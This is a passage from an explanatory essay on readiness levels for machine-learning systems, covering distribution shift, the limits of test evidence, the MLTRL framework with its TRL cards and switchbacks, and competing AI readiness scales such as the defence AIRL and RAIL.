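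Héder also argues, less convincingly, that the scale must work for procurement because defence and space agencies use it so widely and few papers criticise it there. In the survey by Tomaschek and colleagues, 75 of 167 respondents said that customers required them to use the scale, and a supplier who needs the contract will report a level whether or not it is informative.

A coarse scale is easiest to defend when people discuss the evidence behind the number. When Bombardier's reviewers argued about whether a definition called for a test or a simulation, they were at least discussing evidence, and the project could then decide which one to pay for. A funding body that only checks whether an applicant has written "level 6" on a form gets much less from the scale.

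## Why does a learned system's competence depend on its inputs?

The evidence behind a readiness level is usually a test result, and a learned system's test result is an average over the inputs in the test. Let *f* be the fitted system, *x* an input such as an email, and *y* its correct answer, such as "junk". A loss function puts a cost on each answer. The simplest one charges 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. If *P* is the input distribution, the system's expected error is

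*R*ₚ(*f*) = Eₚ[loss(*f*(*x*), *y*)].

The symbol Eₚ means an average over *P*, in which the loss on each kind of case is weighted by how often that kind occurs. With the simplest loss function, the expected error is the share of answers that are wrong. The expected error depends on both *P* and *f*, so it can change while every number inside the system stays the same. A test score estimates the expected error only for the distribution the test cases came from.

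### Three kinds of shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the input distribution that developers built or tested a system on and the one it is used on. It takes three basic forms, which often occur together.

| What shifts | What stays the same | Example for a spam filter |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs | The correct answer for any given input | An office receives more mail in Spanish |
| The frequency of outcomes | What the cases with each outcome look like | Junk falls from half of all mail to a tenth |
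| The relation between inputs and outcomes | The inputs | An office starts to want a newsletter that it used to treat as junk |

Statisticians call a shift in the inputs "covariate shift". In lecture slides at Columbia University, Tian (2024) calls a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes "posterior drift".

Suppose a system that reads paper forms gets 98% of those in block capitals right and 70% of those in joined-up handwriting. If 5% of the forms are in joined-up handwriting, its overall accuracy is 0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 70% = 96.6%. If that share grows to 40%, accuracy falls to 86.8% and the system makes almost four times as many mistakes, even though it reads each kind of form as well as before. Developers who recorded the two accuracies separately could have used the new proportions to predict the fall, but this works only for groups that somebody thought to record.

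A change in how often an outcome occurs can do damage that overall accuracy does not show. For example, a screening test for a disease might have 90% sensitivity (the share of ill people it flags) and 90% specificity (the share of healthy people it clears). The table shows the results for 1,000 people.

| | 20% have the disease | 2% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people flagged | 180 | 18 |
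| Healthy people flagged | 80 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 69% | 16% |

The test is right for 90% of people in both settings, so its expected error is the same if every mistake counts equally. But a doctor who could act on most alarms in the first clinic would find that about five in six are false in the second. An assessor who looked only at accuracy would see no reason to change the rating.

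A change in the relation between inputs and outcomes is harder to detect because it also makes the old test out of date. If the office now wants the newsletter, the filter's original test set still labels it as junk. The filter would get the same score on that test as before while still blocking mail that people want. Detecting the problem requires new cases labelled according to what people want now.

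### What a clean test record proves

Even a long run of successful tests can only show that a system's failure rate is probably below some level. A system that fails on a share *p* of cases has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of passing *n* random tests. If *p* is 0.1%, its chance of passing 3,000 tests is about 5%. Developers who see no failures in 3,000 random tests can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%.

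The developers' 3,000 test cases support a maximum failure rate of 0.1% only for the distribution the developers sampled. Suppose that 1% of cases in the field are of a kind the tests never included, and that the system fails on half of them. Those cases alone add 0.5 percentage points to the failure rate, five times the supposed maximum. Running ten times as many tests of the old kind would lower the apparent maximum to 0.01% without removing any of these failures. If the developers had instead drawn their 3,000 cases at random from the field, they would have seen about 30 cases of the new kind and about 15 failures.

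### Bounding the error in a new setting

Developers would often like to know how badly a system might do in a new setting before they collect correct answers there. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit. One of their examples is a spam filter that developers train on the mail of existing users and then give to a new user. Leaving aside a term for sampling error, the result is

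error in the new setting ≤ error in the old setting + ½*d* + λ.

Here λ is the lowest error, summed over the two settings, that any single classifier of the same type could achieve. The other term, ½*d*, measures how much the settings differ for classifiers of that type. It is the largest difference, across all pairs of such classifiers, between how often the two disagree in the old setting and how often they disagree in the new one.

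Let *g* be the classifier with the lowest combined error on the old and new mail. The filter's error rate on the new mail is at most *g*'s error rate there plus the rate at which the two disagree. That disagreement rate is at most ½*d* higher than on the old mail, where it is at most the sum of their error rates. Combining these bounds gives the limit, where λ is the sum of *g*'s error rates on the old and new mail.

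Developers can easily measure only the old error. Ben-David and colleagues first derived a limit that compares the distributions over every possible set of inputs, but nobody can estimate that difference accurately from a finite sample. They introduced *d* because developers can estimate it without correct answers, by training a second classifier to tell old mail from new. The more easily the classifier separates them, the larger *d* is. Finding the best such classifier is computationally intractable in most cases, so developers approximate it. They also need a sample of the new mail, which they may not have before the filter is in use.

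The sampling term can also be large. For a simple linear filter that looks at about 1,000 words, with a million unmarked messages from each setting, the term is about 0.68 at 95% confidence, which adds 68 percentage points to the maximum error. The term grows with the classifier's flexibility, so for a large neural network the theorem's maximum error would usually be above 100%, which is too high to be informative.

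λ is the most awkward term. Estimating it requires correct answers from the new setting, and a developer who had those could measure the filter's error directly. Ben-David and colleagues expect λ to be small in the cases where moving a system is worth trying. That is reasonable if users broadly agree on what counts as junk, but it assumes away a large change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. The theorem is a good account of what has to hold for a system to transfer well. It seldom gives a number that an assessor could put in a report.

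### Equal scores, different behaviour

So far *f* has been one fixed system, but developers choose it from many candidates, and their tests may not distinguish a robust one from a fragile one. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many systems that do about equally well on test cases from the training distribution. These systems may behave very differently from one another on cases from other distributions.

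Researchers trained 50 copies of an image classifier, ResNet-50, that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines arbitrary choices such as the starting values. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions of them, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary photographs poorly predicted its score on the pixelated ones.

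D'Amour and colleagues found a similar problem in a system that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. They trained ten copies and tested them on images from a camera type missing from the training data. The copies' accuracy varied more on these images than on the standard test. Two copies gave almost equally trustworthy probabilities of disease on the four familiar camera types, but the trustworthiness of their probabilities differed markedly on the new one. Only 287 images came from the new camera type, but chance would not readily explain the extra variation.

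A training procedure is underspecified when the data do not favour a bad rule over a good one, so which rule the developers get is partly luck. A misleading pattern in the data is a different problem, because it does favour the bad rule. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin cancer classifier that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Any model that fitted those data well would probably use the marks, because they did predict cancer in those data.

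Models newer than those of 2020 have the same problem. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) describes six versions of a language model adapted to transcribe speech, each trained with a different random seed. On recordings like those in the training data, their word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the version that had done best on the familiar recordings did worst. All six started from the same values, so the seed affected only the order of the training data and which connections were randomly switched off during training. Six versions of one system are a small sample, but the gap is too wide to dismiss.

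ISO requires that people can reliably reproduce a mature technology, but developers of a learned system could repeat the whole procedure, match the original test score and still get a system that performs much worse on unfamiliar speech. Test evidence for a learned system therefore applies to one set of fitted numbers and does not automatically carry over to a retrained version.

Commercial models with similar scores can also rely on different information. In *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), Gu, Fu and colleagues tested six models on medical questions with images. On questions from the journal *JAMA*, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 86.6% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84.8%. Without the images, GPT-5's score fell by 3.7 points and Gemini's by 9.9. The researchers also selected 175 questions from another journal that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. GPT-5 answered 37.7%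 of these correctly without it, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

This shows that part of the score came from cues that might be absent in a hospital. It doesn't predict how the models would do there, because nobody would ask them to read a scan without supplying it. In a more direct test, Gu and colleagues took 40 questions and replaced each picture with one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, though they acknowledge that some of the new pictures may have been harder to read. Newer models have since replaced all six models and may do better.

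### The objection that all engineering depends on its environment

An engineer could reply that none of this is special to learned systems. A telescope mirror that works at 30 kelvin may fail at 10, and every good test report states the test conditions. Software engineers also had a version of the expected-error formula long before modern machine learning. *Quantifying Software Validation* (Musa and Ackerman, 1989) describes a program's operational profile, a list of its inputs and how often each occurs. In an example from Musa (1999), 18% of a telephone service's operations are answered voice calls, 17% are unanswered voice calls and 15% are fax calls.

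Testers pick cases at random in the proportions given by the profile and record how long the software runs between failures. They can then state its reliability for what Musa and Ackerman call a "probabilistically defined environment". A buyer and supplier can agree on a profile, which the buyer then uses to decide whether to accept the product. Like *R*ₚ(*f*), the failure rate is an average over an input distribution. The simplest version of the method assumes that neither the software nor its profile will change.

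Musa and Ackerman also knew that software can behave erratically. They point out that an input that works and one that fails may differ by only one bit among thousands. Introducing a 1990s handbook on software reliability, Lyu adds that software does not wear out but can become less reliable when people abruptly change how they use it, which is essentially distribution shift.

Hand-written software, like a learned model, can fail on unfamiliar inputs, which defeats the simplest case for treating AI differently. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, point out that a model might reach readiness level 7 and still fail on inputs outside its training distribution. They contrast this with mechanical systems, which they say typically fail in predictable and repeatable ways. People wrote every line of the Ariane 5 guidance software, yet it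 failed on an unfamiliar flight path.

Hardware ratings can also go out of date, because parts wear out. But engineers can find wear by inspecting the part, while they cannot tell from a spam filter alone that the mail it receives has changed.

### Can engineers rank the inputs by severity?

A narrower difference remains despite the objection. ECSS lets a proven component keep its level in the "same or less severe" environment, but this rule works only if engineers can list the conditions that matter and say which are harsher.

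Engineers can usually rank the conditions that hardware will face by severity. Temperature, vibration and radiation each have a scale, and ECSS's level 7 tests on the ground include qualification margins, which take a component beyond the conditions it is expected to face. A part that survives strong shaking does not normally need another test for a gentler launch. The ranking is incomplete, since a new mission may be colder with less radiation, but engineers can compare one condition at a time.

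Ordinary software is an intermediate case. Its inputs are too numerous to list, but its operations can often be listed. A telephone company knows that it handles voice calls and fax calls, and a specification states what should happen in each case. If the full list is too long, Lyu suggests grouping similar inputs. ECSS relies on such lists when it requires software at level 5 to pass tests against its "complete domain of applicability". A spam filter's domain is email, but naming that domain does not list the kinds of message the filter will meet, and no list written today could include the new frauds that will appear next year.

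Ranking inputs is harder still, because their severity depends on the system. The form reader in the earlier example reads joined-up handwriting less accurately than block capitals. A form reader trained mostly on joined-up handwriting could do the opposite. The same move from one office to another would then be harsher for one product than for the other.

D'Amour and colleagues tested ResNet-50 and BiT, a larger classifier trained on much more data, on several kinds of difficult images. Some came from ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in varied settings and positions.

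| Test images | ResNet-50 accuracy | BiT accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 72.3% |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 52.0% |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 55.5% |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 51.5% |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 46.2% |

ObjectNet was easier than pixelated images for ResNet-50 but harder for BiT. The comparison is imperfect because ObjectNet covers fewer types of object. The four artificial distortions had the same order of difficulty for both classifiers, so a difficulty ranking may hold across systems when the conditions are similar enough. It is least dependable when the inputs differ in several ways at once, as they do between two offices or two hospitals.

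People can't safely judge how much a distortion will harm a model by how severe it looks to them. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested models that answer questions about images, using 42 distortions at three levels of severity and seven simple changes such as flipping the picture. On 869 questions that depend heavily on the image, severe darkening lowered nine models' scores by an average of 1.6 percentage points, while a mild blur, like looking through textured glass, lowered them by 8.1 points. Turning the picture upside down did more harm than 39 of the 42 distortions at their most severe.

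The ranking also changed with the task. Inverting the colours cost 10.1 points on those questions but only 1.4 on a second set that required more reasoning. Saxena and colleagues set the severity levels separately for each distortion, so "mild" blur and "severe" darkening were not on a common scale. An assessor would have the same problem, because no common severity scale exists for images in general. However, most of the mild distortions did little harm. All the models were also open-weight, with at most 30 billion parameters, so larger models may be less erratic.

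Some shifts can be ranked after the fact. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) examines detectors of AI-written text. The researchers measured how often a classifier confused the writing of two language models, which is close to how Ben-David and colleagues estimate *d*. The more alike two models' writing was, the better a detector trained on one did on the other, with a correlation of 0.755. That correlation accounts for a little over half of the variation, and the researchers call their analysis of model pairs suggestive. The method also requires samples from the new model, so a developer could not have used it before that model existed.

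Developers also cannot count on the system to recognise unfamiliar inputs. According to *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026), a detector facing unfamiliar material was right on only 69% of the samples where its confidence score was high. Adding training data from several other sources helped but did not fully solve the problem.

Learned systems therefore differ from other technology in degree, but the difference matters for the reuse rules. Where a single measurable condition dominates, such as background noise in a recording, developers could set a limit much as they would for hardware, after checking that errors rise steadily with the noise. In most other cases, they have no sound way to call a new setting "less severe", so they would have to show that it is the same or retest the system on a labeled sample of inputs from the new setting.

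## How does the MLTRL framework work?

Machine Learning Technology Readiness Levels (MLTRL) is a maturity scale for learned systems that runs from level 0 to level 9. It keeps the space agencies' staged reviews, adds requirements for data and code at each level, and treats a return to a lower level as a normal part of development. *Technology Readiness Levels for AI & ML* (Lavin and Renard, 2020) outlined the idea, and *Technology readiness levels for machine learning systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2022) presented the full version with worked cases.

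A level can describe a model, a data pipeline, a piece of software or a combination of these. As at NASA, a system takes the level of its least mature part. At the end of each level, reviewers either move the technology up or give the team a list of remaining tasks.

### The ten levels

| Phase | Level | Data | Reviewers | What the team must show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 0: First principles | None yet, but a plan for getting suitable data | The research lead | Sound hypotheses and a research plan |
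| Research | 1: Goal-oriented research | A small sample, real or synthetic | The research team | Rigorous experiments, whether or not the results are good |
| Research | 2: Proof of principle | Public benchmarks or simulated data | Not specified | Support for the earlier research claims, in a form others can reproduce |
| Prototype | 3: System development | Mostly as at level 2, with subsets set aside for tests | Applied AI staff and engineers join | Sound software, with version control for models and data |
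| Prototype | 4: Proof of concept | Real data that represent the intended use | Researchers, engineers, domain experts and product managers | Usefulness in at least one application, on several datasets |
| Prototype | 5: Capability | As at level 4, on a larger scale | Research and product stakeholders | Completed research tests and a draft of the product requirements |
| Product | 6: Application development | Data from other sources, and inputs altered to test robustness | Not specified | Product-quality code and compliance with regulations |
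| Product | 7: Integration | A fixed "golden dataset" for comparing versions, and critical scenarios | Not specified, though quality assurance has a key role | Thorough tests of the model and the data pipelines |
| Product | 8: Mission-ready | Automatic logs of inputs and performance | All stakeholder groups | Evidence for every technical and product requirement |
| Deployment | 9: Deployment | Continuous logs of inputs and predictions | Owners and other stakeholders, at regular intervals | That no part needs to return to a lower level |

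A company developing a spam filter could use a public collection of old emails at level 2. At level 4, it would need real mail from the kind of office that will use the filter. At level 6, it would add mail from other sources to see how well the filter works on it. At level 8, it would run the filter in "shadow mode", sorting live mail without acting on the results.

MLTRL's levels do not match NASA's levels of the same number. A component reaches NASA's level 4 by working in a laboratory, whereas MLTRL's level 4 requires real data from the intended use.

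MLTRL sets no pass marks, such as a maximum error rate or a minimum number of test cases. Lavin and colleagues let each organisation adapt the framework, so two companies could both report level 8 after very different tests. They do ask teams to score each requirement's risk as the probability of failure times a value from 1 to 10. A requirement with a value of 10 and a 2% chance of failure scores 0.2, but it would score 1.0 at another site where the chance of failure was 10%. The probability depends on the input distribution, so a risk score also applies only to the setting it came from.

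### The TRL Card

Each technology has a TRL Card, a document that the team updates at every level. It lists the owners, the reviewers and the versions of the code, model and data. It also records things that often only the developers know, such as the model's assumptions, biases in the data and unusual cases that cause trouble.

One example is a card for a system that helps pathologists examine brain tissue for cancer. A first model arranges microscope images by similarity, without being told what they show. A medical expert then picks out points of interest, and a second model classifies the tissue. A preprint of the same paper, *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2021), shows part of the card. The card puts the system at level 4 and reports accuracy above 97% on the five main types of brain cancer. But it lists the product's owner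 and reviewer as "S. Wozniak / S. Jobs", so at least part of it is made up, and the accuracy figure may be too.

The card's warnings are more useful. They state that the training and production images must come from "the exact same sensor(s)", and that changing the imaging source will require retraining the full model. An expert must stay involved, and nobody has yet validated the system for other diseases. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board wanted explicit restrictions like these for any equipment containing software.

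### Planned returns to lower levels

A switchback is a return to a lower level. It involves more than retraining, because the part that goes back loses its level and has to pass the reviews again. The Methods section of the 2022 paper describes three types of switchback.

| Switchback | Reason for the return | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | The team finds a technical gap, often while joining parts together | Back one or two levels, or from 6 to 3 |
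| Review | Reviewers send a part back, often because priorities or funding have changed | From 6 or 7 to 4 |
| Embedded | The framework builds the return into the process | From 4 to 2, or from 9 to 4 |

At level 9, any change to a component of the deployed version must go back to level 7 or earlier. This closes the gap in ECSS's software rules, because a retrained spam filter is a changed component even if nobody has edited its code. Lavin and colleagues do not mention retraining in the rule itself, but *A Pioneering Roadmap for ML-Driven Algorithmic Advancements in Electrical Networks* (Cremer, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) interprets it similarly. Its plan for power grids is based on MLTRL and gives retraining as a reason to go from level 9 back to level 7.

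The paper is less clear about how far back a changed component should go. Under the rule for level 9, it returns to level 7 or earlier, but the Methods section describes the same built-in return as going to level 4. The difference matters because level 7 mostly tests how the component works within the existing product, while at level 4 the team has to show again that the method works on real data from the intended use.

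### A hospital buys a new scanner

Suppose a hospital replaces its slide scanner while the brain tissue system is at level 4, the level shown on its card. The level might not change, because the team is still working on its proof of concept. But the old slides would no longer represent the intended use, so the team would have to collect new ones, retrain the model and repeat its tests.

Now suppose the system has already reached level 9 when the hospital starts using the new scanner. The card's key assumption is immediately false. But unless the team counts the scanner as part of the data pipeline, the rule about changed components applies only once the developers retrain the model. Until then, the hospital could be using a "level 9" system on images excluded by the system's own card.

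After retraining, the team would do better to restart at level 4 than at level 7, because it would have no evidence that the method works on the new images. Lavin and colleagues give a similar example of a discovery switchback. A vision algorithm performs well only on a class of camera that may not be available in production, so the team has to go back and validate the proof of concept on a lower-grade camera.

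### The same detector in another factory

The model that arranges brain tissue images came from research on detecting anomalies, and the developers also used the method to find defects in metal surfaces. Such a detector typically gives each image a score and flags images that score above a threshold. Suppose the scores of good parts follow a bell curve centered on 0 and those of defective parts a bell curve centered on 3, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 2. At two other factories, different lighting raises every score by 0.5 at one and lowers every score by 0.5 at the other. The table shows the results for 10,000 parts, of which 100 are defective.

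| Factory | False alarms | Missed defects |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 225 | 16 |
| Scores 0.5 higher | 661 | 7 |
| Scores 0.5 lower | 61 | 31 |

The detector separates good parts from bad ones equally well in all three factories. Moving the threshold by 0.5 would restore the original balance, but engineers first have to notice the shift. They could see it in the scores of ordinary parts, since nearly all of those parts are good. To confirm how many defects the system misses, they would need a set of known defects from that factory, and defects are rare.

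Lavin and colleagues report that shifts between sites significantly upset the balance of false alarms and misses in the real product. The team then added a feature to its automated testing and release process to address this. Lavin and colleagues say the switchback from level 9 to level 4 was particularly useful for bringing in such feedback from the field. They do not report how large the effect was, or whether the product's level changed at the affected sites.

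*Machine Learning Technology Readiness Levels*, the framework's online repository, has a more cautious example, a level 8 card for software that positions solar panels. According to the card, the team should assume that production data are specific to each site. If there is too little local data to validate the software before installation, the developers can install it in a "pass through" mode that collects data, and activate its features in a later update. Even so, the product has a single level on the card, not one for each site.

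### Can a level fall when only the inputs change?

A system's level can fall when only its inputs change, but MLTRL does not require this. The team must monitor the inputs and predictions of a deployed system, partly to learn when to retrain it. The owners and other stakeholders also repeat the level 9 review from time to time and can recommend a switchback. The framework does not specify a maximum interval between these reviews or how large a shift would justify a lower level.

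The ECSS space standards require a new grade when the environment changes, but they do not schedule reviews that could lower a technology's level once it is in service. MLTRL schedules such reviews but requires a return to a lower level only when a component changes.

There are good reasons to leave some of this to judgement. Live inputs change constantly, often harmlessly, and an automatic downgrade could send a working system back for months of tests. One MLTRL case is a NASA project that uses cameras to look for meteors. The system misclassified fireflies and other insects as meteors at its stations in Australia and New Zealand. The team can send doubtful sightings to scientists for checking, which is probably better than returning the whole system to level 4.

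Relying on judgement is riskier in cancer diagnosis. The product's owners would be among those recommending a downgrade, and they have an interest in keeping its level. The developers may also not know that anything has changed. They handed the brain tissue system to a pharmaceutical company to build into its own software, and Lavin and colleagues acknowledge that developers have limited ability to monitor models that run on a customer's premises. According to the card, the system also runs without metadata, so a change of scanner might be detectable only by monitoring the images themselves.

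For a system like this, periodic reviews are not enough. A stricter rule could make each key assumption already on the card a condition of the level. The system would then lose level 9 on the day the hospital started using the new scanner and regain it after passing new tests. This would work for conditions that somebody has written down and can check, such as the type of scanner. It would not catch a gradual change in the patients, which would still require monitoring and review.

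### What is the evidence for MLTRL?

Lavin and colleagues call MLTRL "proven", but their evidence comes from their own projects, with no comparison group. They often say what a team would probably have missed without the framework, and nobody can check these claims. The meteor project expanded its camera network sixfold and discovered ten new meteor showers, but automating the data processing could explain much of that success. The automation began in 2017, three years before the first MLTRL paper, so some of the levels may have been assigned in hindsight.

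The cases do not show whether two review panels would choose the same level, or whether products at higher levels fail less often. Lavin and colleagues suggest that organisations analyse how long their projects spend at each level and which switchbacks are most common. This data could help answer the second question if companies also published what went wrong after release.

Independent researchers have mostly used the scale to rate published studies. *Artificial intelligence in deep brain stimulation for movement disorders* (Souei, Ur Rehman and colleagues, 2026) applied an adapted version to 239 studies of AI for a treatment that stimulates the brain through implanted electrodes. Two reviewers rated each study independently, and a senior colleague settled any disagreements that remained after discussion. They put 86.2% of the studies at levels 2 to 4 and none at level 7 or above. The paper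 does not report how often the two reviewers disagreed, which would have helped show whether assessors can apply the scale consistently.

Only 14 of the 239 studies had tested their system on patients from another institution. Some of the systems also became less accurate within days. One group of sleep classifiers fell from 92% to 76% accuracy between nights. A study can reach level 4 on this version of the scale with old records from a single hospital, so the level is weak evidence of how well a system will work elsewhere or later.

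Souei and colleagues also changed the top level, level 9, to require adoption at several centres, regulatory clearance or both, whereas the original requires continued monitoring. They conclude that clinical AI still needs its own readiness scale.

MLTRL is supposed to improve products through a series of reviews inside a company, and rating papers does not test those reviews. *RAIL* (Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez, 2026), whose scale builds partly on MLTRL, criticizes MLTRL for depending on internal documents that outsiders can rarely see. The power-grid roadmap is a plan based on a survey of about 110 experts, and it does not compare projects that used MLTRL with projects that did not. Al Wahsh, a clinical informatics fellow at the Mayo Clinic, recommends the cards for writing protocols for AI trials but does not evaluate them either.

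MLTRL has not become standard in medicine either. Two other reviews, *Machine Learning for Human-Autonomy Teaming in Surgical Skill Assessment* and *Artificial Intelligence for Neonatal and Perinatal Mortality Prevention*, adapted NASA's scale instead.

### Models that the developer does not control

Many developers now build on a model that another company has trained. Lavin and colleagues criticise the common practice of adjusting such a model on local data and deploying it straight away, which skips levels 5 to 7. They would let a team using an off-the-shelf image recogniser start at level 3. Two years earlier, Lavin and Renard put the starting point at level 4.

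A team can't safely assume either starting level. *Trusted Knowledge Extraction for Operations and Maintenance Intelligence* (2025) tested sixteen existing language tools on aircraft maintenance records without adapting them. The tools were so inaccurate that the researchers rated them at level 1 or 2 on NASA's scale. This is a loose use of the scale, since a mature tool can still be unsuitable for a particular task, but a team that started these tools at level 3 or 4 would have overestimated them.

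The rule about changed components also assumes that the team knows when a component changes. Suppose a company's spam filter uses a language model that runs on a supplier's computers. If the supplier replaces the model, the filter should return to level 7 or earlier, but the company may not know about the replacement. None of the independent uses of MLTRL described here tests how well it handles this situation.

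*MERCI Cards* (2026) proposes a separate framework for language models that could help teams decide whether to adopt a new model. After each round of evaluation, the team issues a card with the exact configuration, the scores and the decision that followed, even if it decided against a release. The team can refer to these cards when a new model comes out.

That works if the supplier announces the change. To catch an unannounced one, the company could regularly rerun the model on the golden dataset from level 7. The test emails stay the same, so if the score moves by more than the model's usual random variation, and the company has changed nothing itself, the supplier has probably changed the model.

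## What do other AI readiness scales add, and do their ratings agree?

MLTRL gives each product a single level, which doesn't show, for example, how broad the product's task is or whether its future users know its limits. Other AI scales address such gaps by plotting readiness against the breadth of the task, requiring minimum scores in several areas, or capping the level for particular weaknesses. These additions make ratings more informative but have not made them consistent. The same study can be at level 3 on one scale and level 5 on another. There is also almost no evidence that the newer scales predict failures better than the original.

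### Plotting readiness against breadth

*Assessing Technology Readiness Levels for Artificial Intelligence* (Martínez-Plumed, Gómez and Hernández-Orallo, 2020) rates twelve kinds of AI for AI Watch, the European Commission's AI monitoring service. It gives each kind several readiness levels instead of one, because a version built for a narrow, controlled setting can be far more mature than a general-purpose version.

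They present the results in readiness-versus-generality charts. The horizontal axis shows how broad a range of tasks and settings the technology has to handle, in steps they define from the scientific and industrial literature. The vertical axis shows the readiness level at each step. A chart for the form reader described earlier might put block capitals on one office's form at level 9, any handwriting on that form at level 7, and any handwritten document at level 4. According to Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, self-driving cars in 2020 were taking off only in "very particular contexts", so driving in a few restricted areas was likewise more mature than driving anywhere.

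A fairly flat line means the broader versions are not far behind the narrow ones, and the technology looks promising. A sudden drop shows where the hard problem is.

Martínez-Plumed, Caballero and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Technology Readiness Levels for relevant Artificial Intelligence technologies*, updated the original ratings and added ratings for other technologies, including systems that generate images and sound and robots that inspect equipment. They still found that only narrow technologies reached the highest levels. The ratings are four years old, and AI has changed so much since then that the method is more useful than the individual levels. The ratings came from published reports, checked by a panel of specialists, not from direct tests of the technology.

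The charts resolve an ambiguity, since "speech recognition is at level 9" means little unless we know whose speech and in what conditions. But their measure of breadth doesn't capture the input distribution. The screening test in the earlier example does the same narrow task in both clinics, so it would have one position on the chart, even though most of its alarms are right in the first clinic and false in the second, where the disease is rarer.

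### Minimum scores for military systems

*A Proposed Framework for Artificial Intelligence Safety and Technology Readiness Assessments* (Browne, Pike and Bailey, 2024) introduced the defence AIRL for AI in national security, which sets minimum standards in five areas. Browne and Bailey describe how the armed forces could check each one.

| Area | What has to be true | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
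| Alignment | The system stays within its commanders' goals, ethical limits and rules of engagement | Experts search for scenarios in which it misbehaves |
| Justified confidence | Test evidence shows that it is reliable enough for the mission | Error rates across many scenarios, including stress tests |
| Governance | Somebody oversees the system throughout its life | Independent audits, version records, monitoring and a way to shut it down |
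| Data readiness | The training and test data cover the conditions of use | Statistics on the data, and test results for each condition |
| Human readiness | Operators know when to rely on the system and when not to | Field exercises and simulator sessions |

Each area is a gate, so excellent data cannot make up for untrained operators. The same weakest-link rule applies to the organisation as well as the machine.

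The strictness of the gates depends on their thresholds, and Browne and Bailey leave some of these undefined. They suggest that a system could pass on alignment if extensive testing finds no violation of certain constraints, but that result would cover only the kinds of scenario tested. They also concede that governance can turn into box-checking. In urgent cases, they would let the military deploy a system that only partly meets one of the standards, if the military records the shortfall and takes steps to limit the risk.

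Data readiness is the most useful of the five for a learned system because it depends on the conditions of use. Browne and Bailey give the example of a drone whose vision system was trained only on summer images. Its data readiness would be low for winter operations, even if it were high for summer. They also recognise that a system can become "un-ready" after deployment, and want a new failure in the field to trigger a reassessment.

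According to Vasquez and colleagues, the 2024 case studies include commercially mature systems at level 9 on the ordinary scale that score as low as 1 on the defence AIRL. Browne and colleagues describe these systems as hypothetical, so although the scores show how harsh the rules can be, they are not evidence that low-scoring products go on to fail.

### Capping the level

The unified AIRL of Vasquez and colleagues combines MLTRL, the AI Watch levels and an older set of readiness dimensions for AI and data. It has nine levels, based mainly on where the developers have tested the system. Levels 1 to 4 are for systems in the laboratory, levels 5 and 6 for systems in relevant conditions, and levels 7 to 9 for systems in operation.

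Assessors then look for weaknesses in six dimensions: the specification of the task, access to data, data quality, the legality of using the data, expert knowledge, and the choice and tuning of the algorithm. Each dimension sets a cap, which is 9 if there is no known problem, and 6 or 4 if there is one. If ℓ is the level that the tests support and *c*₁ to *c*₆ are the caps, then

level = min(ℓ, *c*₁, …, *c*₆, ρ).

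The last term, ρ, is 7 for a system in a regulated field whose description does not mention certification, and 9 otherwise.

One of their cases is a 2023 thesis by Alvarez on detecting tomatoes in images. The tests supported level 5. However, the thesis states that its real validation set was unbalanced, which means that some classes had many more examples than others. This capped data quality at 4. If nothing else limits the level, the calculation is

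min(5, 9, 9, 4, 9, 9, 9, 9) = 4.

Whether the thesis deserved to lose a level is debatable. If the classes are just as unbalanced in the greenhouse, an unbalanced test set is the right one for estimating the overall error there. It may contain too few examples of the rare class to measure performance on that class, but that depends on the number of examples, not on the imbalance itself. The rule penalises class imbalance, although a mismatch between the test set and the place of use matters more.

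The rule also treats omissions as neutral, so the thesis would have stayed at level 5 if Alvarez had left out the sentence about the validation set. Vasquez and colleagues chose this rule because they designed the scale for rating written descriptions, and they found that a language model would otherwise penalise authors for things they had not mentioned. In a full readiness assessment, where the assessors can question the developers, the same rule would reward developers for not disclosing problems.

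Two of the other rules are stricter than MLTRL's. A team that builds on a pretrained model gets no credit for that model's maturity, whereas MLTRL lets a team using an off-the-shelf model start at level 3. Assessors must also rate a system at the breadth its developers claim. A tomato detector with results from one greenhouse gets a lower level if its developers claim it works anywhere than if they claim it works only in that greenhouse. This rule accounts for breadth, as the AI Watch charts do, but still gives each system a single level.

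New scales continue to appear. *Prompt Readiness Levels (PRL)* (2026) proposes nine levels for prompts, the written instructions that companies give to language models, with minimum scores so that strength in one area cannot offset weakness in another. *Adapting the Technology Readiness Level (TRL) Framework to Automated Vehicle Development* (2025) pairs the ordinary levels with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. Vasquez and colleagues also mention an eleven-level scale that requires data audits and legal compliance before technical work, and another "AI readiness level", which concerns Italian firms' adoption of AI.

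### The same theses under four sets of rules

Vasquez and colleagues automated their scale in a program called RAIL, which uses a language model as a panel of experts. One expert judges the test evidence, and six others each look for problems in one dimension, without seeing one another's answers. Ordinary code takes the minimum of their answers, and a chief expert can lower the result but not raise it.

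They compared RAIL with three simpler methods, in which the same model read the rules of one scale and chose a level in a single step. All four methods rated ten master's and doctoral theses from one institute. The table shows how many theses each method put at each level.

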